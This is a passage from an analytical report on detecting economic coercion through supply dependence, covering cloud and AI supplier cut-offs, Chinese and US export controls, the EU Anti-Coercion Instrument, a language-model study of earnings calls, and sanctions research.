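Researchers can also use outages to measure dependence that no register records. In a 2024 working paper described by the FSB, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in how much returns varied and in the gap between buying and selling prices. Many investors were apparently using ChatGPT to trade, though few would have appeared in a survey of financial firms. The FSB cites the paper as an early example of a possibly useful method, but warns that cause and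 effect are hard to establish in this area.

### When a supplier really cuts someone off

Deliberate cut-offs are rarer, and the best-known recent ones involve office software. On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns about 49%. Four days later, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, which said it had received no notice and had paid for its licences in full. Employees lost their email and Teams accounts. Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian company, for email, and also went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July.

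The European sanctions led an American company to cut off an Indian one, although neither India nor the United States had imposed them. Market share figures would not have revealed this legal reach. Replacing email took days rather than months, though this is only a rough estimate. The total harm is harder to judge from this case. Nayara's refinery cut its output that summer, but the sanctions had also frightened off shipping companies, so the cut cannot be attributed to the lost email alone.

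The second case concerns Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), whom the United States sanctioned in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, but acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected after the company and the court had been in contact.

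Both versions could be true, since one official can lose an account while the organisation keeps its service. It is unclear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected Khan, and under how much pressure. Administrator logs and the letters between Microsoft and the court would probably show which. Either way, Khan lost the account after a government that owned none of the equipment put him on a sanctions list. In October 2025 the ICC was reported to be replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative, evidently because it considered itself exposed.

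In June 2025 there was a cut-off closer to the AI supply chain. Windsurf, which made a programming tool, said Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf kept operating by offering other companies' models and buying some access to Claude through third parties, but it had too little capacity at first. Some of its customers could therefore replace Claude, but not immediately.

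### Why an accidental outage is weaker evidence

Outages and deliberate cut-offs both reveal who needs a service, but outages are weaker evidence of whether customers could replace it. During the AWS outage, the company's engineers were working to restore service, so it made sense for many customers to wait. A customer that did nothing for 15 hours may have been unable to switch providers, or may have decided that switching was not worth the trouble. Nayara had no such reason to wait, so its search for another email provider is better evidence of whether it could switch.

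Surviving an outage can also make a customer look safer than it is. A developer might keep copies of its model in two regions of the same cloud. If one region fails, the second takes over, and the developer seems to depend very little on any single site. But if the cloud company closes the account, the developer loses access to both copies, the backups and the controls for moving them.

An outage can also make a customer look more dependent than it is. A single customer that lost its account might recover faster because it would not have to compete with thousands of others for a replacement.

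An outage also doesn't show whether the supplier would withdraw a service on purpose or has the legal right to do so. A past cut-off does show this, at least for one customer under one set of laws. But Microsoft's cut-off of Nayara doesn't show what a customer would concede to avoid being cut off, because Microsoft made no public demand.

### The cost and danger of keeping registers

Firms have to pay staff to fill in registers, and supervisors have to pay staff to check them. In a 2024 trial of the DORA registers, only 6.5% of almost 1,000 firms passed all 116 data-quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. But if a bank leaves out even one company code, supervisors may be unable to link two subsidiaries to the same cloud provider.

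The FSB recommends matching the effort to the risk, and some of its members suggested asking a few valuable questions instead of many. That seems right for detecting coercion, because most of the benefit comes from knowing which function uses a service, who ultimately supplies it and how long it would take to replace. Information about low-risk contracts, such as a small insurer's contract for a staff newsletter, adds almost nothing.

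A good register is also dangerous if stolen. A thief could search the combined DORA data for services that support critical functions, have no substitute and would cause serious harm if they stopped. Like a chip registry, the data would show where a threat would work best. A cloud company already knows its customers, but it might learn from the data which of them have no exit plan.

Supervisors may depend on the suppliers they watch. The Dutch financial markets authority, which supervises part of the country's financial sector under DORA, uses American cloud services and says switching is not easy, according to NL Times. This does not show that the authority keeps the registers on those services, but an auditor should ask whether it does.

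The published lists reveal little because they name suppliers but not which banks use them or for what. Suppliers learn more in Britain, where the Treasury tells each company it designates which of its services the authorities consider material. The company needs to know this to protect those services, but it also learns where its customers are most exposed. Authorities could limit this danger by keeping customers' exit plans and replacement times out of the designation letters and storing them separately from the list of contracts.

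## How can a power to coerce be recognised when it is declared but not used?

A declared power is easier to find than a latent one because its holder has put it in writing. For instance, China has rules that would keep several minerals from American buyers, but it has suspended the rules until January 2027. These rules show only that China claims a power. An investigator still has to find out whether China could enforce them, how much harm they would do, and what China wants in return.

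### A test with five parts

| Part | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| A right to withhold the input | The law, export order or contract clause, including who may invoke it and on what grounds |
| A practical means of withholding it | Licence refusals, customs records, administrator permissions or a past cut-off |
| A serious loss to the target | Stocks, the time needed to find a replacement, and the earnings lost meanwhile |
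| A bearable cost to the holder | Lost sales, damages owed to customers, and likely retaliation |
| A demand or condition | A letter, a public statement, or the terms on which the holder offers to lift the measure |

Whether a declared right to withhold chips, cloud computing or data gives its holder real power depends on whether the holder is able to withhold them, how much the target would lose, and how much the holder itself would lose. A holder that makes a demand backed by this right is using its power to bargain, even if it never withholds anything.

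The holder's own cost of carrying out a threat is the easiest part to overlook. The developer that pays its cloud company $3.6 million a year would lose about $3.5 million if its account closed without notice. Closing the account would cost the cloud company $600,000 in rent if it took two months to rent the same chips to someone else. It might lose almost nothing during a chip shortage, or a full year's payments during a glut. The threat would therefore be much easier to believe during a shortage, even though the contract would be the same.

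A holder that sets no demand or condition may be trying to deny an input rather than to coerce. For example, a government that wants to keep chips out of another country's weapons may not be willing to sell them for any concession. This can harm the buyer just as much as coercion would, but the buyer has no terms it could accept to get the chips. A rule meant to deny chips can also become a means of coercion if the government later offers to relax it in exchange for something.

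### China's suspended mineral controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in motors, hard drives and chipmaking machines. China refines most of the world's supply. It has restricted exports of rare earths and other minerals in several rounds, but only some of these controls are in force.

| Control | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exports to US military users of dual-use items (goods with civilian and military uses) | December 2024 | In force |
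| Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Licensing of seven rare earths, for all countries | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth rules, for all countries | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

The October rules, the most ambitious, would have required a foreign company to get a Chinese licence to export its own product if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the product's value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if they involved the most advanced chips or AI with possible military uses. China suspended the rules for a year in November 2025, before most of them had taken effect. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Ministry of Commerce extended the suspension by two months while negotiating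 a lasting trade deal with Washington.

China has a legal right to withhold the minerals, because suspending a rule leaves its text in place. Both suspensions have end dates, so the controls return in January if the ministry does nothing.

The April licensing is the best evidence that China has the practical means. Exporters of the seven rare earths already have to apply to the ministry and say who will use the material. The suspension of November 2025 did not cover these licences, so officials can still delay a shipment without announcing a new policy. China has less control once goods have left the country. After it banned antimony exports to the United States, US customs records showed unusually large shipments arriving from Thailand and Mexico. To enforce the October rules, China would have had to trace tiny amounts of metal through foreign factories, although it could have refused further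 supplies to a company it caught breaking them.

The licensing also gives some evidence about losses. Applications piled up in spring 2025, China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it was short of magnets. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI chips. An investigator could get it by asking toolmakers and chip factories how many months of magnets and gallium they have in stock, and how long a new supplier would take to qualify.

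China would lose little in sales by restricting rare-earth exports. They earned roughly half a billion dollars in 2024, and magnets a few billion more, out of total goods exports of about $3.6 trillion. Retaliation could cost China much more. A day after it announced the October rules, President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Each round of controls also gives other governments a reason to fund mines and refineries elsewhere, which would weaken China's power in later years.

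None of the published rules contains a demand, so investigators have to infer one from surrounding events. The gallium ban came a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, the April licensing two days after it announced worldwide tariffs, and the October rules ten days after it extended its export restrictions to more Chinese companies. This timing fits a demand that the United States back down, but it also fits simple retaliation. The suspensions are stronger evidence, because China agreed to them in a deal in which the United States lowered tariffs and suspended its own new rule. Since then, China has in effect attached a condition to its controls.

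#### Beijing's account and its critics

China's government describes the controls as a matter of national security. In October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce said that they were not bans, that it would approve applications for civilian use, and that it was worried about rare earths in military equipment. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the ministry. Zhou says the controls protect security and help prevent instability abroad, and that clear signals let companies prepare for changes in supply. Zhou also says the latest suspension shows "continued goodwill and flexibility".

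Critics see the controls as leverage. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called the October rules economic coercion against every country and an attempt to seize control of global supply chains. European officials also objected that their companies needed licences because of a quarrel between Beijing and Washington.

Each account fits some of the facts. When China suspended the wider gallium ban, it kept the ban on supplying US military users, as one would expect if security were a real aim. But a government that thought the October rules essential to its security would be unlikely to trade them for lower tariffs. The same objection applies to the United States, which also gave up a rule it had justified on security grounds.

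Licensing records could help show whether the main aim is security or leverage. If it is security, refusals should depend on what the buyer makes, whereas if it is leverage, civilian buyers should wait longer when their government is in a dispute with China. An investigator could compare waiting times for similar magnet orders from several countries before and after a dispute, but the ministry does not publish these records. Industry associations could collect approximate figures from their members.

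### A suspended American rule

The US rule in the exchange came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. BIS keeps lists of foreign companies that American exporters may not supply without a licence. Its affiliates rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company in which companies on these lists together own at least 50%, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). A chip designer owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would be covered, even if BIS did not know the designer existed.

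BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* links the suspension to the talks in South Korea at which China agreed to suspend its October controls. Thompson Hine notes that the American suspension applied to every country, although the White House presented it as part of a bilateral deal.

According to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025), the Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS took further action. Anyone applying the test after that date needs to check for a later BIS order before calling the rule suspended. China extended its own suspension the day before the deadline, which suggests that bargaining was continuing but does not show what BIS did.

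A threat is easier to carry out when the control returns automatically. A government normally has to decide to impose a control and defend that decision to its own exporters. When the return is automatic, officials would have to act to prevent it, and the other side has a deadline for offering something.

The rule gives BIS a clear legal right, but BIS depends partly on private companies to apply it. American exporters have to find out who owns their customers, and ownership records are often incomplete. Egan and colleagues advised companies to use the year's pause to fill these gaps, which would also make the rule more effective if it returned. An affiliate's loss depends on how much it relies on American chips or tools, and American suppliers would lose sales. As with China's controls, the demand appears in the terms of the exchange, not in the rule itself.

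The suspension removed a quick way of restricting thousands of companies, but BIS could still restrict any of these unlisted affiliates by adding it to the agency's lists by name. Kharon, a company that sells data for sanctions checks, quotes BIS as saying that it would "continue to evaluate" them.

### Suspension clauses in cloud contracts

Almost every cloud contract gives the provider some right to suspend service. AWS's standard agreement, for example, has allowed it to close an account for any reason with 30 days' notice, and to suspend one as soon as it notifies the customer for reasons such as a security risk or an unpaid bill. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, which outsiders rarely see.

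The provider also has the practical means, and Anthropic's withdrawal of Windsurf's direct access to Claude shows that an AI supplier may use them. But a clause that appears in millions of contracts is weak evidence about any one customer. Most suspension clauses exist so that the provider can stop spam, fraud and attacks, and they require only that customers follow the rules.

Investigators can learn more from the details of a suspension clause than from its existence. The grounds for suspension matter most. A customer can avoid suspension for non-payment by paying, but it cannot protect itself against a clause that lets the provider suspend service "for any reason" or at a government's request. It also matters whether the customer can retrieve its data afterwards and whether an independent party can review the decision.

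A longer notice period reduces the customer's loss. With 30 days' notice, the developer could keep earning for the first month of its three-month move and would lose about $3 million instead of $3.5 million. With 90 days' notice, it would lose about $2 million, the same as in a planned move. A customer could therefore weaken the provider's power by negotiating a longer notice period, without finding a new supplier.

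Some contract clauses limit what a government can do through the provider. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments. A challenge would give customers more time and put a greater burden on the government that issued the order. But if Microsoft lost in court it would have to comply, so a customer with this clause still needs an exit plan.

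A demand usually appears outside the contract, in an email or a meeting. Suppose a developer's contract lets the provider close its account with 30 days' notice, and the provider's account manager writes that the company "will have to review the relationship" if the developer signs with a rival. The clause and the email meet the first and last parts of the test together, but not alone. Auditors who ask only for contracts will miss such demands, so they should also ask for correspondence from the weeks around a renewal or dispute.

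### The European Union's legal test

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, which came into force in December 2023, defines economic coercion in law. The European Commission was already preparing it when China blocked imports from Lithuania in late 2021 in a dispute over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. The instrument applies when another country takes, or threatens to take, a measure that affects trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state take, stop or change a particular action. The measure or threat must also interfere with choices that the EU or the member state is entitled to make for itself.

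A threat alone is therefore enough. The law tells officials to consider five factors:

- how severe, frequent, long-lasting and wide-ranging the measure is, and how much pressure it creates
- whether the country has a pattern of interfering in this way
- how far the measure intrudes on the sovereignty of the EU or the member state
- whether the country is acting on a legitimate concern that is recognised internationally
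- whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter by other means

The procedure has four steps:

1. The European Commission examines the case, normally within four months, either on its own initiative or after a well-supported request.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, which represents the member states, to confirm this. The Council decides by qualified majority, usually within eight weeks, so no single country has a veto.
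3. The EU asks the other country to stop, and may also ask it to repair the damage. The two sides can negotiate or use a mediator or a court.
4. If that fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures, with member states voting on its proposal. They include tariffs and limits on services, investment, public contracts and intellectual property rights.

The European law requires a purpose, which the five-part test identifies from the demand. Under the law, the target's loss is one factor among several, and the threatening country's ability to bear the consequences of carrying out its threat is not a factor. This makes sense for a law meant to stop improper pressure, since a government can try to coerce someone and fail, but an investigator measuring power needs to assess that ability. The law also covers only conduct for which a state is responsible, so it would not apply to a cloud company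 that threatened a customer for its own ends.

China's October rules would be a difficult case under this law. The EU would have to show that China wanted something from the EU or a member state, and although the rules would have hurt European companies, the concessions that ended them came from Washington. A dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, fits the definition better. The Dutch government took control of important decisions at the company in September 2025. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory and called on the Dutch government to reverse its decision, which the government suspended in November.

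The EU did not start the procedure over Nexperia, and as of early 2026 it had never used the instrument. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, six of them EU members, until they accepted a deal for the United States to buy Greenland. He stated both the penalty and the demand. President Macron of France wanted the EU to be ready to use the instrument, but Trump dropped the threat within days.

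The instrument is itself a declared power, and the five-part test shows where it is weak. The EU has the legal right to restrict access to its large market, but in practice it can do so only if a majority of governments agree, and some of them fear retaliation more than others. The full procedure can also take most of a year, while a factory without magnets may have to stop within weeks.

### What companies tell investors about threats

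Lawyers and officials can apply such tests to one dispute at a time. Economists have tried to detect government pressure on a much larger scale, using what companies say in public. In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025) used language models to read transcripts of earnings calls and analyst reports. On earnings calls, managers of listed companies present their results and answer questions from financial analysts. The analyst reports, which assess a company or an industry, came from the bank J.P. Morgan and the research arm of the credit-rating company Fitch.

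The collection has grown quickly. An early version of Clayton, Coppola and colleagues' *Geoeconomic Pressure*, from April 2025, used 359,297 earnings calls and 131,242 reports on single companies. The total was about 800,000 documents by June 2025, according to Columbia Business School, and 1,220,431 by March 2026, according to slides for *Geoeconomic Pressure* (2026). The most useful addition was a set of transcripts from Chinese companies. For 2024, the original source of earnings calls covered 3,333 American companies but only 161 Chinese ones, while the new source covered 4,871 Chinese companies.

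#### Two readings of each document

The models process the documents in two stages because answering detailed questions about every one would take too much computing. In the first, a model identifies documents that discuss tariffs, sanctions, export controls or a few other policies, even if they don't use those words. It should include a manager's remark about losing a market because of new licensing rules, but exclude a phone company's discussion of its "tariffs" (price lists).

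In the second stage, the model answers about 55 questions on each document that passed the first. It records which country imposed the measure and on whom, which products are involved, and whether the company changed its prices, investment, suppliers or stocks. The model may record a change only if the company attributes it to the policy. If a firm mentions tariffs and then a new factory without connecting the two, the factory does not count as a response to the tariffs.

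The model also separates measures already in force from those that may come. It recorded a current measure for Caterpillar, a machinery maker that told investors in April 2019 that tariffs had cost it $70 million in one quarter. It recorded a future measure for Dollar Tree, a retailer that described in December 2024 how it might respond if the incoming administration imposed tariffs. The model should also record a future measure for a company worried about China's suspended rare-earth rules.

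#### Measures in force and measures threatened

In most periods, companies said more about measures in force than about possible ones. The main exceptions came after Trump's election victories in 2016 and 2024, when companies talked more about future tariffs than existing ones. In early 2025 more than 20% of American companies reported harm from the prospect of tariffs, a larger share than reported harm from actual tariffs at the height of the 2018–19 trade war.

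A declared power can change behaviour before anyone uses it. Companies usually reacted more strongly to measures in force than to threatened ones. The only response more common under threats was "monitoring", which means watching events and postponing decisions. For export controls, monitoring was 6.7 percentage points more common under threatened measures than under current ones, after allowing for differences in country, industry and date. Companies that faced only a threat were also much more likely to change suppliers or expand than to leave a market.

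Companies mostly responded to tariffs by changing prices, while those in countries targeted by export controls often increased research and development. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Maggiori, 2026) lists building the blocked technology themselves as one reason Chinese companies do this. If they succeed, they will lose less from the next cut-off, and the country that imposed the controls will have less power.

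The research result has changed as the data have grown. In the March 2026 slides, being in the targeted country raised a company's chance of reporting more research by about 33 percentage points if it was Chinese, but by only 3 if it was not. A later calculation in Pflueger (2026), *Discussion*, uses more than twice as many observations and puts the figures at 37 and 18 points. The finding about Chinese companies looks robust, but other companies may respond this way too.

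Clayton and colleagues also tested whether the United States restricts the products that China would find hardest to replace. They ranked industries by the measure of power based on spending, market share and substitutes, using 2018 trade data from before most of the controls. According to Simonovska (2026), in *Discussion of “Geoeconomic Pressure”*, an American company in an industry near the top of the ranking was about 2.8 times as likely to report export controls as one in the middle. This suggests that governments choose chokepoints deliberately, though the measure explains only a small part of which companies are affected.

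Simonovska studied the relationship from the buyer's side, using separate records of export restrictions, and estimated that doubling the United States' dependence on imports of a product is associated with about a 30% higher risk of restrictions. An investigator with limited time could therefore start with the products a country depends on most.

#### How reliable are the models' answers?

Clayton and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on the model or the wording of the questions. For 3,000 documents they tried 20 versions of each set of questions on two models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They then calculated a reliability ratio:

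variation between documents ÷ (variation between documents + variation caused by changing the wording or model)

A ratio of 1 would mean that changing the wording and the model made no difference. Excluding the most drastic rewordings, the ratio averaged 0.78 within a single model and 0.70 across both models. Simple questions, such as whether tariffs affected a company, often scored above 0.9, while the question of whether the company had cut research scored about 0.5. The data are therefore more reliable for identifying pressure than for describing its effects.

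A comparison with human readers gave similar results. Research assistants read about 500 documents from 2025 and judged whether tariffs had affected each company. Three models gave the same answer on 94% of the documents, and the assistants agreed with that answer 94% of the time. On the 30 documents where the models differed, Llama, which produced the main results, matched the assistants only 11 times. The models missed affected companies more often than they wrongly counted unaffected ones, so correcting for the errors raised the estimated share of affected companies in 2025 from 37% to 44%.

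Manela (2025), in a discussion of *Geoeconomic Pressure*, doubts that agreement between models proves much, because they are trained on largely the same text and can make the same mistakes. Manela's main worry is that models trained on recent news, which covers the use of rare earths as a weapon in a trade war, may interpret a call from 2010 with hindsight. Manela suggests this may explain why Brexit, which threatened new tariffs between Britain and the EU, does not show up in the study's graphs. Human readers have hindsight too, so checking the models against them would not reveal the problem. Manela recommends using models trained only on text that predates each document.

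The March 2026 slides partly answer this criticism. When Clayton and colleagues hid company names, dates and other clues, 14 of 17 results changed by 13% or less. But the result for domestic investment weakened by 41%, so the models may have used outside knowledge for some answers.

Iacoviello (2026), in *Discussion of “Geoeconomic Pressure”*, objects to the number of yes-or-no questions. A "yes" to higher investment doesn't show how much a company will invest or how sure it is, so Iacoviello would prefer fewer questions, with answers on a scale. Iacoviello also suspects that simpler models answer "no" too readily, which fits the undercount in the human check. In support of “Geoeconomic Pressure”, a separate index of sanctions news rises around the same events. Iacoviello helped build this index from three American newspapers. A language model produced it too, so it is a better check on company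 managers' bias than on hindsight.

#### What investors do not hear

The study can detect only what someone tells investors or writes for them. Clayton and colleagues matched their data to 100 Chinese companies on American export-control lists and found that only 25 had ever reported an effect of export controls. The other 75 may have suffered no harm, but some probably had reasons to keep quiet. Managers may not want to criticise their own government or alarm shareholders. Russian companies largely stopped holding calls with investors after the sanctions of 2022. Analyst reports help with managers' reluctance, since an outside analyst has less reason to protect the company, and they show overall trends similar to those in the calls.

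Private companies, universities and ministries don't hold earnings calls, so many users of AI chips and cloud services are missing from the sample. Manela asks whether the finding that most pressure passes between the United States and China also reflects the sample, which includes many companies from those two countries. In older sanctions databases, which people compiled by reading newspapers and policy documents, European countries impose sanctions most often and African countries are the most frequent targets.

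The biggest gap for the five-part test is the lack of data on what the government demanded. The models record who imposes a measure, on whom and with what effect, but not the demand, which companies often don't know. When the United States pressed ASML to stop selling advanced machines to China, it reportedly threatened to extend American export law to those machines, but its talks with the Dutch government were confidential. ASML's earnings calls show the lost sales, but not what the United States offered or threatened in those talks.

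Investigators can use the data for the part of the test about losses. *The GCAP Geoeconomic Monitor* (Bargellesi, Cataldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where anyone can look up which measures a company reported and how it responded, with a warning where the models disagree. If magnet buyers reported building up stocks because China's rules might return in January, that would be evidence that they expected a serious loss. Their silence would be harder to interpret because, as Clayton and colleagues warn, managers and analysts talk most about a measure when it is new. A threat that China renews every two months may therefore no longer be mentioned on the calls while companies are still preparing for it.

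## Why is it hard to tell an unused threat from one that has already worked?

Suppose the cloud company in the earlier examples would like the developer to stay away from rival clouds. A year passes, the developer's account stays open, and the developer signs with nobody else. There are four possible explanations:

- The cloud company has no power over the developer, which could move cheaply but hasn't wanted to.
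- The cloud company has the power but no wish to use it.
- The cloud company threatened the developer in private, and the developer obeyed.
- The developer guessed what the cloud company wanted and complied before anyone asked.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this habit of complying before anyone asks the "rule of anticipated reactions". The journalists in Lukes's example follow it when they censor themselves. Because the cloud company never has to ask, it may not know that it has got its way.

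From outside, the year looks the same in all four cases. A declared power, such as China's suspended mineral controls, leaves a text to examine, but a private threat or a correct guess may leave no public record. An investigator could miss successful coercion by treating the quiet year as proof that no power exists, or could treat it as proof of fear and accuse a company that did nothing.

### Threats that worked before anyone carried them out

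Researchers who study economic sanctions have worked on this problem for decades. Many had concluded that sanctions mostly fail. A widely used list by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott put the success rate at 34% for 1900 to 1990. Drezner (2003) argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that such figures come from the wrong cases.

Sanctions reduce trade for both sides. A target that would give in under sanctions is better off giving in before they are imposed, and a government that would not carry out a threat is better off not making it. So when a threat works, there tend to be no sanctions for researchers to count. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when observable cases differ systematically from unobservable ones.

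Only five of the 116 cases on the older list ended with a threat. Both sides have reasons to hide such cases. The target does not want to be seen giving in, and the government that made the threat may want to spare an ally embarrassment or hide that it backed down. For Russia in the 1990s, Drezner found 39 threats or uses of sanctions, while another list recorded five.

To get round the secrecy, Drezner studied American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules. US law sets out a formal procedure for these disputes, so officials usually make their threats openly. He counted a case as a success if the target made significant concessions and carried them out.

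| American demand | Threatened only | Success rate | Imposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 71 cases | 56% | 15 cases | 33% |
| Better labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental protection | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The United States succeeded 115 times in these disputes, 90 of them without imposing sanctions, so a study of imposed sanctions alone would have missed more than three-quarters of the successes. Some of the other 25 were close to being successful threats, because several countries changed their environmental policies within days, once they saw that the United States was not bluffing.

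Chance could explain the small gap for trade disputes, but not the gaps for labour and the environment. A more serious problem is that governments may settle small demands early because they are small, which would produce the same table even if no target had thought ahead. The disputes also concern matters such as fishing rules and import barriers, where governments may give way more easily than they would over security. Drezner replies that higher stakes should lower the overall success rate without changing the stage at which successes happen.

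Even these data leave out some cases. Drezner acknowledges that some countries probably complied before Washington threatened anything, which would make coercion look weaker than it is. Washington may also have dropped some threats because it expected them to fail, which would make coercion look stronger.

### A game of threats

If threats work best when nobody has to carry them out, it is puzzling that governments ever impose sanctions. T. Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers offered an explanation in 1999 with a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others will do. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, set out the steps. The game begins after one government, the sender, has threatened another:

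1. The target gives in or holds out.
2. If the target holds out, the sender backs down or imposes sanctions.
3. If the sender imposes sanctions, the target complies or stands firm.

Some targets are weak and would comply soon after sanctions began. Others are tough and would rather bear the sanctions than give in. The sender knows how common each type is but cannot tell which type it faces, so a weak target can try to pass as a tough one.

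Suppose the sender threatens 100 targets, 60 weak and 40 tough. The sender gains 5 if it gets its way. It loses 1 from imposing sanctions if the target soon complies, and 2 if the target stands firm. A weak target gets zero if it gives in at once and gains 3 if it holds out and the sender backs down. It loses 3 if the sender imposes sanctions and it then has to comply.

If the sender always carried out its threats, every weak target would give in immediately. Only tough targets would then hold out, and sanctions against them would be a waste. If the sender never carried out its threats, every weak target would hold out. Each side therefore has to be somewhat unpredictable, and with these numbers the game settles as follows:

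| What happens | Targets |
|---|---|
| Weak targets give in to the threat | 40 |
| Targets hold out and the sender backs down | 30 (10 weak, 20 tough) |
| Weak targets comply after sanctions | 10 |
| Tough targets stand firm under sanctions | 20 |

Neither side can do better by changing its strategy. A third of the targets that hold out are weak, so a sender that imposes sanctions has a one-in-three chance of gaining 4 and a two-in-three chance of losing 2. That averages zero, the same as backing down. A weak target that holds out has an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 3, which also averages zero, the same as giving in.

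Sanctions work in only 10 of the 30 cases in which the sender imposes them, because most weak targets have already given in to the threat and the remaining targets are mostly tough. The sender gets its way in another 40 cases without imposing anything, for a total of 50. It still has to impose some sanctions that will probably fail, because otherwise weak targets would stop believing its threats.

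In the other 70 cases, the sender imposes no sanctions. Its threat worked in 40 of them and failed in 30. If it made its threats in private, an outsider would see nothing happen in any of the 70 and could not tell which threats had worked.

### What happened when researchers tested the game

Morgan later tested the model with Yoshiharu Kobayashi. They used the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data, which cover 1945 to 2005 and record threats as well as sanctions. The 625 threats with enough information ended like this:

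- 134 targets gave in, fully or partly, before any sanctions.
- 206 targets held out, and the sender never carried out the threat.
- 285 targets held out and faced sanctions, and 93 of them then gave in.

Targets gave in 39% of the time when the sender did not carry out its threat, compared with 33% when it did. The difference is in the same direction as in Drezner's data but much smaller, at about 7 percentage points instead of 25. More than half of the successes still came before any sanctions.

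Morgan and Kobayashi mainly wanted to know whether governments take each other into account as the game requires. If a weak target gains g when its bluff succeeds and loses l when it fails, the sender should impose sanctions with probability g/(g + l). In the example, this is 3/(3 + 3), or 50%. Raising the loss from 3 to 9 would lower the probability to 3/12, or 25%. A target that holds out despite the risk of such a heavy loss is probably tough, so sanctions are less likely to be worth imposing.

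Contrary to the model's prediction, senders imposed sanctions more often when they expected them to hurt the target badly. The model also predicts that targets will give in more readily when the dispute matters a lot to the sender, but they gave in less often. The data initially fit one prediction, that threats work less often when sanctions would be expensive for the sender, but this result lost its statistical significance after Morgan and Kobayashi controlled for trade, alliances and other differences. They still found essentially no support for the mechanism when they left out trade disputes, counted negotiated settlements as successes and corrected for selection.

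The measurements were rough. Coders used news reports and histories to grade the expected costs as minor, major or severe, and they counted a dispute as important to the sender only if it concerned security. Measurement errors can hide a real effect, but they are a less convincing explanation for effects opposite to those the model predicted. The test is also more credible because one of the model's inventors ran it and reported the failure.

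Morgan and Kobayashi suspect that the model misrepresents the cost of sanctions. Governments impose sanctions through laws that bind companies, and those companies then find new partners, evade the law or close. Much of the loss may therefore occur once, as companies adjust, instead of continuing until the target complies. In the earlier example, the developer loses about $3.5 million if its cloud account closes without notice. It might concede a lot to avoid that loss, but once it has paid to move, the old provider has little left to offer. Threats would then work better than sanctions even if nobody was bluffing. Morgan and Kobayashi offer this explanation for their results but do not test it.

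Other evidence for a selection effect does not depend on the details of the game. Nooruddin's *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy* (2002) analysed American sanctions since 1945 and found that unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them more likely to fail. Drezner objects that this model has no threat stage and conflates the success of sanctions with how long they last. Bapat and colleagues, cited in *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American aid and coercion, used the TIES data and found that threats of severe losses work far more often than others. Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats with a clear demand were also more likely to succeed.

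An investigator can reasonably assume that visible cut-offs are a poor sample of coercion and make it look less effective than it is. But there is not yet a theory for estimating how many threats worked without being carried out from the number that visibly failed.

### Restraint that preserves power

A supplier may also leave its power unused because using it would drive customers away. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton and colleagues show that a dominant state can gain by committing to limit its coercion.

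Suppose a country's banks earn 100 a year using a payment system that a dominant state controls. They would earn only 60 using the country's own system, because few people use it. If everyone in the country switched to the domestic system, it would improve, and the banks would earn 80.

If nothing restrains the dominant state, it can demand 40 of the 100 that the banks earn on the foreign system, leaving them with 60. The country's government expects this, so it keeps the foreign system out and builds up its own, on which the banks earn 80 and the dominant state gets nothing. If the dominant state instead binds itself to take no more than 10% of what the banks earn, they keep 90 by using the foreign system, and it collects 10. The home system remains small, so the dominant state could still do great harm by cutting the country off.

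In this model, international rules that restrain a powerful state can help it keep its power. A long period without threats would then be a sign of other countries' dependence as well as of the state's good behaviour. This assumes that the rules are binding, because a promise the state could drop at any time would do less to discourage other countries from building alternatives.

The same reasoning could apply to a cloud company, although Clayton and colleagues do not model one. A provider that pressured its customers would give them a reason to keep their software portable, so it may hold back. An investigator who suspects this should check whether anything, such as a contract term, a court or a regulator, would stop the provider from changing its mind. If not, customers are protected only as long as holding back serves the provider's interests.

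### Did Nvidia's customers fear slower deliveries?

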